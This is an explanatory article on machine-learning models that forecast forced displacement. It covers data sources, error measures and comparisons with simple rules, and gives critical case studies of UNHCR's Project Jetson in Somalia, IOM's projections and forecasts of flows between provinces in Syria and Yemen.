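# Predicting Forced Displacement with Machine Learning: Models for Specific Countries and Crises

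## What displacement models predict and how they are tested

Forced displacement is the movement of people driven from home by conflict, persecution or disaster, either within their country or across a border. Aid agencies have to estimate it ahead of time because tents, food and medical staff take weeks to bring in, and field offices constantly make such estimates when they plan and ask for money. Machine-learning models are meant to automate some of this work. A modeller collects past figures on displacement and on its possible causes, such as fighting or failed rains. A program then searches these figures for patterns that may still hold next month or next year.

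Published models differ considerably in what they forecast and how hard it is to forecast. A five per cent error can be an achievement or worse than useless, depending on how much the number was likely to change.

### Who counts as displaced

The statistical categories of displaced people come largely from the UN refugee agency, UNHCR. It defines refugees as people outside their country who have recognised protection under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a regional treaty or a temporary scheme, and people in a similar position whose status has not been formally decided. Asylum seekers have applied for protection and are waiting for a decision. Internally displaced persons (IDPs) have fled for similar reasons, or from a disaster, but remain in their own country. UNHCR uses a further category, "other people in need of international protection", for those abroad who probably need protection but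 fit none of its other categories.

UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) reports that 117.8 million people were forcibly displaced at the end of 2025. The total had fallen by 5.4 million over the year, the first fall in a decade. UNHCR's *Figures at a glance* gives a preliminary count of 118.2 million for the end of June 2026: 41.7 million refugees, 8.6 million asylum seekers and 69.4 million people displaced within their own countries by conflict or violence. These groups add up to more than the total because some Palestine refugees in Gaza are also internally displaced, and UNHCR counts them once in the total.

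The total number of displaced people fell in 2025 because of returns. Some 14.7 million people went back to their country or area of origin that year, many of the refugees among them under pressure, as UNHCR (2026) acknowledged when it released the figures. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), a body of the Norwegian Refugee Council that compiles worldwide figures, found that the number of people living in internal displacement because of conflict fell by 7 per cent during the year. But its *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026) also reports that conflict caused 32.3 million new movements inside countries, nearly 60 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest figure on record.

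### Stock and flow

Both of IDMC's numbers are correct because they measure different things. A stock is the number of people living in displacement at a given moment, while a flow is the number who move, arrive or register during a given period. About a third of the conflict movements in 2025 were temporary evacuations from Tehran, which add to the year's flow but may not add to the stock at the end of the year. A person who flees three times in a year adds three to IDMC's flow and at most one to its stock.

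A stock can also barely change while many people move. The world's refugee population rose by only 40,100 in the first half of 2026, according to UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends*. In the same six months, about 1.4 million people fled to other countries and about 1.4 million refugees went home. Researchers have often used the yearly change in stock as a proxy for flow, but UNHCR warns against this in the notes to its *Forced displacement flow dataset* for this reason.

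Another weakness of stocks as a forecasting target is that they can jump for administrative reasons when nobody has moved, so a model can miss the jump without missing any displacement. In 2025, the UN agency for Palestine refugees switched from counting people registered in Lebanon to counting people living there, and its figure dropped from 486,300 to 228,300. Administrative changes can also affect flows. UNHCR lists 165,400 people as having fled Myanmar in 2025, but attributes the increase in Bangladesh largely to better biometric enrolment of Rohingya, some of whom had arrived years earlier.

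### What a modeller has to decide

In *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022) draw on their forecasting work at UN Global Pulse, a UN data-science initiative, to list nine decisions behind any displacement model. A few of these decisions largely determine how to interpret the results.

A displacement model may cover whole countries, provinces, districts or individual camps. In an early statistical model by Martineau, the outcome was only whether a country had produced more than 5,000 refugees between 1996 and 2005. That may help to identify long-run causes, but it is of little use to someone deciding where to put a water tank. Forecasts for smaller areas are more useful for such decisions, but the data are noisier and less complete. The modeller also has to choose whether to count arrivals in a place, departures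 from it, movement within it, or the flow between each pair of places. Aid teams mostly want forecasts of arrivals. Flows between pairs reveal more about routes, but few countries have the records needed to model them.

The horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecast looks, should depend on how the forecast will be used. If an office must order supplies six weeks in advance, a forecast for two months ahead is about right. Data delays lengthen the horizon further, because a forecast for next month may have to rely on figures from the month before last. In its Somalia project, UNHCR chose to forecast one to three months ahead for each region, while the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model forecasts one to three years ahead for whole countries. The shortest-range forecast is the nowcast, an estimate of the present made before official figures arrive. Errors usually grow with the horizon,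 by an amount that depends on how far the series tends to drift.

Displacement models can predict either a number, such as 1,218 arrivals (regression), or a category, such as "large increase" or "warning" (classification). Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz point out that an exact figure can suggest more certainty than the model has, and that a category may be enough if the threshold between categories has a practical meaning, such as the number of extra arrivals that would require a new shelter.

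Many modellers forecast the logarithm of displacement instead of the raw count. On a logarithmic scale, forecasting 1,000 arrivals when 100 come counts as the same error as forecasting 100 when 10 come, although the first forecast is off by 900 people and the second by 90. Training on logarithms therefore puts more weight on accuracy in ordinary months, and less on spikes, than training on raw counts does.

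### Where the outcome data come from

No single source covers all displacement. Refugee figures are based on registration by the host government, UNHCR or both. Registers exist to give people papers and assistance, and their errors follow from that purpose. UNHCR notes that registering people is easier than removing them, so registers tend to inflate over time, and a camp's recorded population can change abruptly when staff verify the list. Registers also miss people, especially those who live outside camps. Asylum statistics can be hard to compare because some countries count applications per case, which may be a whole family, and some have switched to counting persons. In an example from UNHCR, applications appear to rise from one year to the next, but multiplying the earlier figure by the average case size of 1.4 shows that they fell.

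The main source of detailed data on people displaced within their own country is the Displacement Tracking Matrix of the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency. It operated in 91 countries in 2024, according to IOM's *DTM Insight February 2026* (2026). Enumerators visit camps, informal settlements and host communities and ask key informants, such as a mayor or a district official, how many displaced people are there and where they came from. They cross-check the answers against other sources where any exist, according to IOM's *Mobility Tracking* guidance. Separate teams count people passing through border crossings and bus stations.

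IDMC compiles its estimates from other sources, and many national models take their yearly totals from it. For its 2025 estimates, it reviewed more than 4,500 documents from 630 sources. It estimates that there were about 68.7 million conflict IDPs at the end of 2025, while UNHCR reports 64.2 million because it counts only people it protects or assists. Two models that predict IDPs in the same country may therefore have different targets if one uses IDMC data and the other uses UNHCR data.

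Displacement data have large gaps, which have recently widened. At the end of 2025, data were incomplete or outdated for 73 per cent of the countries and territories that IDMC monitored for conflict displacement. IOM ran fewer assessment rounds than the year before in 19 of 26 countries, including 11 where it ran none. In Mozambique, the last full assessment took place in March, before violence triggered another 235,000 movements between September and November. The most recent assessment in Afghanistan dated from July 2023. A lack of money is much of the reason. The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data says that IOM had to cancel the contracts of more than 100 enumerators in Sudan, and that UNHCR and IOM both reported cuts of around 40 per cent in data staff at the start of 2026.

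Displacement data are not missing at random, which makes the gaps more harmful. Enumerators cannot enter the places where fighting is worst, and those are often the places that people are fleeing. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz conclude that a model trained on such data forecasts only measurable displacement in accessible areas. Missing data also affect testing. Where nobody has done a recount and the old estimate stands, a forecast of "no change" will appear to be perfect.

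### From a table of inputs to a forecast

Displacement models tend to use similar inputs. Conflict data often come from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), which records the date and place of individual battles, explosions, attacks on civilians and protests. Food prices come from market surveys, and data on rainfall, river levels and vegetation come from weather stations and satellites. Models nearly always include past displacement too, sometimes with values from six or twelve months earlier to account for seasonal floods. Some researchers add phone records, night-time lights or social media.

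These inputs can help predict displacement without causing it. For example, the taxi fare between two cities may rise and fall with the number of people fleeing, though it explains very little about why they flee. The inputs also have gaps. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that World Food Programme enumerators made a third fewer visits to markets in 2025.

The modeller arranges all of this as a table. Each row might be one district in one month, with columns for deaths in fighting, the price of maize, rainfall and last month's arrivals, and a final column for the arrivals that followed. A decision tree splits the rows into groups by comparing one column at a time with a cut-off. It might first separate the rows where more than 400 people arrived last month, then split those by whether more than 20 people died in fighting. To choose each split, the program tries many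 columns and cut-offs and keeps the pair that best separates rows with high arrivals from rows with low ones. It then repeats the search within each group. The forecast for a new district and month is the average outcome of the past rows in the same final group.

A single tree with enough questions can end up memorising its table, accidents included. This is overfitting, and the two most common methods in the field are ways to limit it:

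- A random forest grows hundreds of trees and averages their forecasts. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the rows, and may choose from only a random subset of the columns at each question, so the trees make different mistakes and the average cancels some of them.
- Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence. Suppose that the forecast so far is 300 arrivals for a district that in fact received 500. The next tree trains on the shortfall of 200, and the program adds a fraction of its correction, perhaps a tenth, before it fits another tree to whatever error remains.

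Both methods handle thresholds and combinations well, such as violence that matters only when food is also expensive. Neither accounts for the order of events in time, so the modeller has to add past values as extra columns. Both are also poorly suited to unprecedented events, which is a problem because the events of most interest are surges, the sudden large rises that include the start of a new crisis. A random forest averages outcomes from its training table, so if no district there ever received more than 8,000 people in a month, it cannot forecast 20,000. Boosting can forecast somewhat above the highest outcome in the table, but its forecasts also level off once the inputs go beyond the table's range. Forecasting percentage changes instead of counts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

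### Measuring the error

Let $y_i$ be the true value in case $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the forecast, and $n$ the number of cases. Two measures recur in the literature, root mean squared error (RMSE) and mean absolute percentage error (MAPE):

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}$$

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{y_i-\hat{y}_i}{y_i}\right|$$

RMSE is measured in people, and it gives large misses extra weight because it squares each error. If four forecasts each miss by 10 people, the RMSE is 10. If three are exact and one misses by 40, the average miss is still 10 but the RMSE is 20. In a country where the capital receives many times more people than a remote province, errors in the capital will therefore largely determine the score.

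A forecast of 150 against a true value of 100 adds as much to MAPE as a forecast of 15,000 against 10,000. This gives small places a lot of weight, perhaps too much. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100 per cent, while the error of one that is too high has no limit. Choosing the model with the best MAPE therefore tends to favour one that forecasts too low, which is arguably the worse error for an aid agency. MAPE is undefined where the true value is zero.

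Warnings need other measures. Precision is the share of warnings that proved right, and recall is the share of actual surges that had a warning:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{correct warnings}}{\text{all warnings}} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\text{correct warnings}}{\text{all surges}}$$

In a hypothetical set of 200 district-months, 20 have surges. A model issues 30 warnings, and surges follow 12 of them, so its precision is 40 per cent (12 of 30) and its recall is 60 per cent (12 of 20). Its overall accuracy, which also counts the district-months where it correctly gave no warning, is 87 per cent. Never issuing a warning would be 90 per cent accurate but catch no surges, so overall accuracy is close to meaningless for rare events.

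### Why the rival matters

Forecasts of stocks can mislead in a similar way. For example, a model might predict that the number of IDPs in a country will fall from 1,000,000 at the end of one year to 980,000 at the end of the next, when it actually rises to 1,030,000.

| | IDPs at end of year | Change over the year | Error in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1,030,000 | +30,000 | |
| Model | 980,000 | −20,000 | 4.9% |
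| No-change forecast | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2.9% |

The developers could truthfully report an error below 5 per cent, but the model predicted a decline in a year when displacement grew, and an agency that trusted it might have cut its budget. The simplest rule, that the next value will equal the last, was more accurate and used no data on conflict or rainfall. Most of the million people were displaced before the year began and remained so, so any method that starts from last year's figure counts them correctly.

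The same is true of the real totals. A no-change forecast made at the end of 2024 would have put the world's displaced population at about 123.2 million a year later. The actual figure was 117.8 million, the first fall in a decade, so the forecast would have been off by 4.6 per cent. For the refugee stock in the first half of 2026, a no-change forecast would have been off by about 0.1 per cent, but it would have given border officials no warning of the 1.4 million people on their way.

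A percentage error is therefore hard to interpret on its own. It is more useful to divide the model's error by the error of a no-change forecast on the same cases. A ratio below 1 means the model is more accurate than the no-change forecast. In the invented example, the ratio is 50,000 to 30,000, or about 1.7. A model with a slightly higher RMSE than the no-change forecast may still be useful, because it might predict a surge, which a no-change forecast can never do.

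Flows vary more than stocks, so the last value is often a poor forecast, and the historical mean, an average of past values, can be harder for a model to beat. That average may cover the past year or the whole record, or give recent months more weight. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz tried 70 such variants and treat the choice of simple rule as something to learn from the data. They add that the real alternative to a model is whatever field staff would have guessed without it. Few organisations record those guesses, so hardly anyone can compare a model against them.

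### Testing on the past and on the future

A model can always fit the data it trained on, so a fair test uses other data. In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher shuffles the rows, splits them into, say, ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats until each part has been used for testing. This is too lenient for displacement. If the test row is a district in June, the training set probably includes the same district's May and July, so the model only has to fill in a value between them. A good score shows that the inputs and the outcome have some stable relation, but not that anyone could have forecast June's value in May.

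A hindcast tests a model on past data in chronological order. For example, the researcher trains on data up to December 2022, forecasts January 2023, adds January to the training data, forecasts February, and so on. Some researchers keep all earlier months in the training set, and others drop the oldest as they add new ones. Either way, the early forecasts may have little training data behind them. Hindcasts are the standard evidence in this field, and a careful one can show that a method would have worked over a particular past period.

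Hindcasts can still overstate a model's accuracy in ways that are hard to detect from outside. If a researcher fills a gap in the March data with an average that includes April, the model uses information that was not available in March. Revised figures cause the same problem. UNHCR's mid-year numbers are preliminary, and a researcher who runs a hindcast some years later will probably download the final ones, which no forecaster had at the time. If a team tries dozens of models on the same test years and publishes the best one, some of that model's lead over the others is luck.

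A live forecast, such as the Danish Refugee Council's forecast for 2025, rules out this kind of leakage because it is published before the outcome is known. But evidence accumulates slowly, since an annual model gives only one result per country per year, and the same wars and aid cuts affect all the countries in a given year. A live forecast can also change the outcome it predicts if help arrives early enough that people stay where they are. Publishing in advance does not solve the counting problems either. A change in method would have made a forecast of the number of Palestine refugees in Lebanon at the end of 2025 wrong by more than a quarter of a million people.

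## Somalia: UNHCR's Project Jetson

In 2011, drought and a long war brought famine to Somalia, and hundreds of thousands of people fled to neighbouring countries. UNHCR's camps in Ethiopia took in nearly 2,000 of them a day, according to Holmstrom's university case study, *Project Jetson*. Staff at Dollo Ado, just across the border, recalled spending a whole year's budget for nutritional screening and protection within a few months. When drought returned in 2017, UNHCR staff in Somalia and Dollo Ado feared a repeat, and the Somalia office asked the agency's Innovation Service for help.

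Project Jetson began in the middle of that year. According to UNHCR's *1. Introduction*, a page of the project's public documentation, the Somalia office had originally wanted planning scenarios with different displacement figures, and the Innovation Service proposed machine learning. Field staff wanted to know where people were moving, when they would arrive and how many would come. They also asked whether as many refugees would arrive as in 2011. The project's list of questions also included how much a forecast improves when data on climate and conflict are added to data on past arrivals.

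### One formula per region

The engineers started with one-month-ahead forecasts for Bay, a region in the south. They used Eureqa, a commercial program that combines inputs into formulas and keeps the ones that fit the data best. *Driving innovation inside and outside UNHCR* (Moreno, 2019) lists about 150 inputs for Bay. They include river levels and, mostly for all 18 regions, conflict incidents, deaths, rainfall, goat prices, the price of a drum of water and past displacement. The project had about seven years of monthly data, so there were more inputs than months.

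The resulting formula takes the larger of two expressions. One is a product of three figures from the month before:

$$0.806 \times (\text{conflict incidents in Awdal})^2 \times (\text{deaths in Sool}) \times (\text{displaced people bound for Bari})$$

The other draws on arrivals in Awdal and on figures from seven other regions. Awdal, Sool and Bari are all in the far north of the country. The formula uses no figures from Bay itself, although Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz later calculated that 65 per cent of the displacement recorded for Bay was movement within the region. In Awdal, people leaving for other regions made up only 2 per cent. A search with more inputs than months of data will nearly always find some combination that fits the past, and this one looks like a coincidence.

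The tests of the first version were too lenient to expose such coincidences. According to UNHCR's *3. Methodology*, Eureqa shuffled the months at random, trained on half of them and tested on the rest. The team also held back later months for a further check. Sofia Kyriazi, an engineer on the project, told UNHCR in an interview that the results were often "completely off", even when the team trained on all the data it had.

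Moreno's slides show three forecasts for Bay, made between one and three weeks ahead, but do not give the year.

| Month | Forecast | Actual arrivals | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | 9,062 | 10,003 | 9% |
| November | 8,928 | 7,750 | 15% |
| December | 9,468 | 9,881 | 4% |

These results look good compared with a no-change forecast, which would have missed by more than 2,000 people in both November and December. But Jetson's three forecasts barely differ, and a constant forecast of 9,000 would have missed by 1,045 people on average, against 844 for Jetson, although the figure of 9,000 benefits from hindsight. Three months in one region are far too few to show whether Jetson predicts better than a reasonable average would.

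In 2019, UNHCR's *Project Jetson* website also advertised "75% to 99% accuracy" without defining accuracy, and Holmstrom reports a claim that the predictions were accurate in 11 of the 18 regions. Neither figure comes with a comparison to a simple rule. According to the website, the team chose models partly by R², which measures how closely a model fits past data. With so many inputs, a model can fit past data closely and still predict the next month poorly.

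### One model for all regions

For the second version, from 2018 onwards, UN Global Pulse joined the project, extended the forecast horizon from one month to three and built an internal dashboard for comparing models. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz replaced the separate regional formulas with a single model trained on all 18 regions. Their data covered the 116 months from January 2011 to August 2020. Pooling the regions gave them up to 2,088 rows of training data instead of 116, and one model to maintain instead of 18, but a shared model may fit any single region less closely, according to UNHCR's *3b. Experiment 2*.

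The model forecasts how many displaced people arrive in each region each month, including people who move within the region, since they also need help. The counts come from UNHCR's Protection and Return Monitoring Network. The Norwegian Refugee Council runs the network through 39 local partners, whose staff interview people at transit sites, settlements and border crossings, according to UNHCR's *Protection & Return Monitoring Network (PRMN) Notes on methodology* (2017).

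Arrivals were uneven. The average was 3,036 per region per month, but the median was 657. Banadir, which contains the capital, Mogadishu, averaged 10,552 a month, while Nugaal averaged 474. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz considered forecasting the logarithm of arrivals or scaling each region's arrivals by its average, which would have given more weight to regions with few arrivals. They kept the raw counts because field staff told them that accuracy mattered most where most people arrive.

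The inputs covered most of what might plausibly drive people from their homes in Somalia:

- conflict incidents and deaths from ACLED
- prices of wheat flour, sorghum, rice, goats, water, petrol, charcoal and firewood, along with the daily wage and the exchange rate
- rainfall, vegetation cover and river levels at seven stations
- cases of cholera, measles and malaria, and hospital admissions for malnutrition
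- driving distances between regions, and whether two regions share a border

The researchers trained the models on arrivals up to December 2018 and tested them on arrivals from January 2019 to August 2020. They chose each model's settings using chronological cross-validation within the training period. This design is a proper hindcast and removes the main weakness of the first version's tests.

### Months with no recorded arrivals

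The monitoring network creates a record only when its staff register an arrival, so a month with no records for a region could mean that nobody came or that nobody was there to count them. Low monthly counts were rare, so Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz judged that a sudden zero was more likely to be missing data than a month without arrivals. They treated every zero as missing and dropped those months from training.

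This removed 53 per cent of the months in the northern region of Sanaag, 44 per cent in Galgaduud, 41 per cent in Nugaal and 36 per cent in Hiraan. Banadir and Lower Juba had no gaps. The assumption is probably right for some regions. UNHCR's 2017 description of the network does not list Sanaag or Nugaal among the regions where its partners worked.

Filling the gaps with estimates would have been worse in at least one respect, because the models could have scored well by learning how the estimates were made. But dropping the zeros removes two kinds of month, and their absence biases the forecasts in opposite directions. Some zeros must be real. If a region received 1,000 people in each of ten months and nobody in ten others, the average after dropping the zeros is 1,000, double the true figure. A model trained on such data has no examples of months without arrivals, so it will tend to forecast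 too many. Other zeros fall in months when fighting drove the monitors out, and a model without those months will tend to forecast too few arrivals in the situations that worry aid agencies most.

Partial gaps are even harder to spot, because a month in which half the monitors stopped work appears in the table as an ordinary month with few arrivals. UNHCR warns that the network does not capture all movements and that its coverage of some regions sometimes shrinks.

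Missing months affect the test scores too. To compare all the models on the same cases, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz scored only region-months that every model could forecast. Some models and simple rules needed the previous 23 months of arrivals, so they left out any case with a gap in that period. The results therefore mostly describe regions where monitoring was stable, and a region like Sanaag can have contributed very little to them.

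### How the models compared with simple rules

The researchers tested eight kinds of learned model against several simple rules. The table gives the RMSE, in people per region and month, for some of them. The perceptron is a basic neural network, and ridge regression is a linear model with a penalty that keeps its coefficients small. The weighted average gives recent months more weight.

| Method | Training, 1 month ahead | Test, 1 month ahead | Test, 3 months ahead |
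|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 6,660 | 6,288 | 6,669 |
| Ridge regression | 6,152 | 6,389 | 7,015 |
| Average of all past arrivals | 7,683 | 6,437 | 6,512 |
| Random forest | 5,760 | 6,471 | 6,754 |
| LSTM neural network | 1,377 | 6,555 | 7,195 |
| Weighted average, 8 months | 7,195 | 6,601 | 6,702 |
| No-change forecast | 8,294 | 8,594 | – |

The best learned model beat the average of all past arrivals by 2.3 per cent when forecasting one month ahead. At three months, the average was the most accurate method, and the same model was 2.4 per cent worse. The typical error (RMSE) was about twice the average of 3,255 arrivals in the region-months scored, mainly because of a few spikes, the highest of which reached 76,267 arrivals.

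The learned models, which used data on violence, rain, rivers, disease and goat prices, did about as well as a simple average of past monthly arrivals. The project had asked how much the extra data improve a forecast, and in this test they hardly improved it at all, at least as measured by RMSE.

What went wrong is clearest in the LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of neural network that reads a series in order and can carry information forward from earlier steps. It used the previous 12 months of arrivals. Its error was 1,377 on the training data, less than a quarter of almost any other model's, but 6,555 on the test data, slightly worse than the average.

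This is overfitting, and short displacement series make it very likely. If 40,000 people arrived in one region in a single month of the training data, a flexible network can adjust its weights until the prices, river levels and earlier arrivals before that month yield 40,000. This lowers the training error a great deal, but that exact combination will never occur again, and the next surge will follow a different one. With thousands of similar surges to learn from, the network would have to find what they have in common. Ten years of Somali data contain only a few, and pooling 18 regions adds less information than the number of rows suggests, because the same drought affects many regions at once.

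The other models also overfitted, as a comparison with the average of past arrivals shows. Ridge regression's error was 20 per cent lower than the average's in training but 1 per cent lower in testing. The random forest's went from 25 per cent lower to marginally higher. This is hard to see in the raw scores, because ridge regression's error rose only from 6,152 in training to 6,389 in testing. Over the same periods, the error of the average, which has no inputs to overfit, fell from 7,683 to 6,437. The test period was evidently easier to forecast, although the short history available in the early years probably also raised the average's training error.

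### The effect of trying 70 rules

Most studies compare their model with one or two simple rules. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz tried 70, consisting of lagged values and three types of average over different numbers of months. They suggest that testing so many partly explains why the simple rules did so well.

The perceptron did much better than the no-change forecast but only slightly better than an average. Its error was 27 per cent lower than the no-change forecast's, and the researchers could have published that comparison alone as a clear success for machine learning. Monthly arrivals in Somalia jump up and down, so any method that smooths out the jumps will look good compared with a forecast that repeats last month's figure.

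Trying 70 rules could also have been unfair to the models, since the best of 70 on the test months would be partly lucky. The researchers largely avoided this by using the training data to choose the number of months for each rule, and the average of all past arrivals needs no such choice. Some hindsight remains on both sides, however. The best simple rule one month ahead in training was the eight-month weighted average, which would have scored 6,601 in the test. The perceptron was also an unlikely pick, because five of the other seven learned models had lower training errors. The gaps between the leaders are too small to support a ranking, but the experiment shows more firmly than a comparison with one weak rule could have that the models had no clear advantage.

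### The case for continuing

Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz still decided to keep developing the models. They argue mainly that an average or a no-change forecast can never flag anything unusual, while a learned model can, at least in principle, respond to failed rains and rising prices and warn of a surge.

The argument is sound, but the researchers' results do not yet support it. In their plots, the models generally failed to reproduce the full height of the spikes, even in the training data. The LSTM came closer on the training data, but apparently only because it had memorised the spikes. Testing the argument would require scoring warnings of surges separately, which the researchers did not do but proposed as future work. One of the models may still have given useful warnings that its RMSE does not reflect. The regional rankings are slightly encouraging because the better models tended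 to do well in high-volume regions such as Banadir, where field staff most wanted accuracy, and poorly in small ones such as Awdal.

They also hoped that the models would reveal what drives displacement by showing which inputs matter most to the forecasts. This argument is weaker, because when a model forecasts no better than an average, its ranking of inputs may largely reflect noise. Many of the inputs, such as river levels, also rise and fall together, so which of them ranks highest can be arbitrary. The formula for Bay, which includes the square of conflict incidents in Awdal, illustrates why a good fit should not be taken to identify causes.

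Finally, they expected methods and resources to improve. That may well be right, but better methods would not have increased the number of droughts in the training data or the number of monitors in Sanaag. The paper ends with open questions about how far ahead displacement can be forecast, how much data this takes and whether a model can work in more than one country.

### What became of Jetson

Jetson's public forecasts stopped early. A September 2020 revision of UNHCR's *3. Methodology* mentions predictions only up to April 2019, and Holmstrom found a notice on the map that its information was out of date. UNHCR had planned a third version for 2019, based on a gravity model, which estimates the flow between two places from their characteristics and the distance between them. In their 2022 paper, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz described their own models as work in progress that needed improvement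 before deployment.

In *Quantifying the effects of climate and conflict on forced displacement*, an article for UNHCR, Smith confirms that Jetson is "no longer in operational use". UNHCR continued part of the work with the University of Essex, where researchers wrote software that downloads satellite images and maps changes in Somalia's vegetation. The aim was to find out how drought affects conflict and, through conflict, displacement. Jetson had not answered this question because it focused on arrivals.

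It is unclear whether Jetson's forecasts ever changed what a UNHCR office did. Holmstrom argues that its accurate predictions probably saved UNHCR tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars, because staff could move resources in advance. But the case study cites no order, budget or staffing decision that followed from a forecast. The team also struggled to get data on time, especially from areas of active conflict.

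### The movement projections

Other organisations have continued forecasting in Somalia. IOM (2023) published projections of displacement and return for the second half of 2023. From December 2023 it worked on a new model with the Danish Refugee Council, which also built the AHEAD model for Burkina Faso and South Sudan. The new model forecasts three months ahead, in line with Somalia's weather seasons, and covers districts, which are smaller than the regions Jetson used.

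Unlike Jetson, the model described in IOM's *Somalia Movement Projections Analysis Overview Sheet* projects the stock of IDPs. It combines IOM's counts of displaced people with new arrivals recorded by the same UNHCR monitoring network that supplied Jetson. It relates past displacement to conflict, rainfall, food insecurity and vegetation, and assumes that nearby districts respond in similar proportions. For the coming three months, it uses violence forecasts from ACLED's model and a set of seasonal climate forecasts. It projects displacement from conflict and climate separately, then adds the two.

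These projections depend on forecasts of conflict and climate, so they can fail even if the displacement model is good. IOM acknowledges that the results become less reliable if either scenario is badly off. One could test the displacement model separately by rerunning past quarters with the violence and rainfall that actually occurred, since any remaining error would come from the model.

In September 2024, IOM's *Somalia Movement Projections Dashboard* (2024) projected that the number of IDPs would rise by more than 95,000, or about 2.6 per cent, to 3.7 million by the end of December. A forecast of no change would have given almost the same total. In March 2025, DG ECHO's *Somalia* (2025), a bulletin from the European Commission's humanitarian department, reported a projected increase of more than 230,000 between April and June, to 4.1 million. IOM published another projection for July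 to September 2025.

IOM did not compare the projections with outcomes in either the 2024 dashboard or the overview sheet. The projections have upper and lower bounds, and about 80 per cent of outcomes should fall between them. With a projection for every district each quarter, IOM could soon check this by counting how many did.

The national total is much harder to check, because nobody knows the true figure precisely enough. The March 2025 projection implies a starting point of about 3.87 million, some 170,000 above the level projected for the end of December. People may have fled in the meantime, or IOM may have revised its baseline. In mid-2025, UNHCR (2025) was still using an estimate of 3.5 million from March 2024, and any projected rise would look wrong against that figure. *1.2. Internally displaced people (IDP) in Somalia*, from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), reports that a government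 survey of selected camps in four cities at the end of 2022 registered 51 per cent of the number of displaced people that aid agencies had estimated there. If the national count were off by even a tenth, the error would be more than three times the increase that IOM projected for the last quarter of 2024.

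## Syria and Yemen: monthly flows between provinces

Jetson's models forecast how many people would arrive in a region from anywhere. Huynh and Basu (2018), in *Forecasting Internally Displaced Population Migration Patterns in Syria and Yemen*, instead tried to forecast the flow between each pair of provinces one month ahead, in two countries at war. They knew of no earlier model of flows of internally displaced people. A journal version appeared online in August 2019 with the same error scores as the preprint.

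The pairwise approach lets a model use conditions at both ends of a route. Fighting in one province may push people out, while cheaper food or relative calm in another may draw them in. It also makes the data table much larger and sparser. Syria's 14 provinces give 196 possible routes, including movement within each province.

### The data

Each row in the two datasets covers one route in one month. The Syrian data come from the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA) and contain 1,505 rows from January 2016 to December 2017. The Yemeni data come from IOM and contain 3,563 rows from January 2014 to September 2017, although a table in the Huynh and Basu supplement gives 3,589. The average flow was 3,099 people in Syria and 564 in Yemen. Flows varied widely, with a standard deviation about four times the average in Syria and five times in Yemen.

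The models used these inputs:

- the number of people who took the same route the month before
- the straight-line distance between the two provinces
- food and fuel prices in both provinces three months earlier, and wages for Syria
- the number of violent events in both provinces, one month and three months earlier
- the date

A forecast for April 2017 therefore used prices from January and conflict data from March. Huynh and Basu chose the three-month lag because market surveys take time to collect and share. They did not apply a similar delay to the displacement data, so they tested the model as if March's flows were known in time to forecast April's.

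The researchers also switched conflict databases, using ICEWS up to 2016 and ACLED from 2017. The two record events at different rates, so the researchers rescaled each to the same average and spread. This makes an average month before 2017 look the same as an average month after the switch, even if the war had eased or intensified. The rescaling also seems to have used data from after the forecast date, which would be a small leak of future information.

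### How the forecasts compared with simple rules

The hindcast test forecast each month using only data from earlier months. It began at month 5 of 24 in Syria and month 23 of 44 in Yemen, by which point every province had appeared in the data at least once. The first Syrian forecasts therefore used very little data. In Yemen, the test began in late 2015, several months after the Saudi-led intervention that March, so it does not show how well the models would have forecast flows as the war escalated.

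The table gives the RMSE in people per route and month, the RMSE on the logarithm of flow, and how often each method correctly predicted a rise or fall. The linear mixed-effects model is a regression whose coefficients can differ between provinces and routes.

| Method | RMSE, Syria | RMSE, Yemen | Log RMSE, Syria | Log RMSE, Yemen | Direction, Syria | Direction, Yemen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
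| Historical mean | 10,587 | 1,332 | 2.15 | 2.10 | 63% | 67% |
| No-change forecast | 10,661 | 1,413 | 2.01 | 1.48 | 59% | 60% |
| Linear mixed-effects model | 10,074 | 1,176 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 70% | 73% |
| Random forest | 9,577 | 1,140 | 1.49 | 1.23 | 70% | 74% |
| Gradient boosting | 9,760 | 1,237 | 1.59 | 1.27 | 68% | 76% |
| Perceptron | 10,283 | 1,589 | 1.59 | 1.44 | 68% | 72% |

The random forest had the lowest RMSE in both countries. In Syria its error was about 10 per cent lower than that of either the historical mean or the no-change forecast. In Yemen it was 14 per cent lower than the historical mean's and 19 per cent lower than the no-change forecast's. Its errors were still large, at about three times the average flow in Syria and twice the average in Yemen.

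The linear model improved on the historical mean by about half as much as the forest did in Syria and four-fifths as much in Yemen, so much of the improvement did not require machine learning. In Yemen, the perceptron did worse than both simple rules.

### Why the gain looks larger on a log scale

Huynh and Basu found that the forest beat the better simple rule by 26 per cent in Syria and 17 per cent in Yemen on the log scale. On raw counts, the gains were 10 and 14 per cent, but the abstract of the journal version reports only the log-scale gains. The gains differ between the two scales mainly in Syria, since in Yemen the forest's lead over the no-change forecast is slightly larger on raw counts.

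An invented case with two routes shows how the scale can change the result.

| | People who came | No-change forecast | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small route | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Large route | 60,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 |

The model's RMSE is only 5 per cent lower when measured in people, because both methods missed most of the large flow. It is 37 per cent lower on the log scale, but nearly all of that gain comes from the small route, where the model's advantage is 60 people. That difference would matter little to someone who has to find shelter for 60,000.

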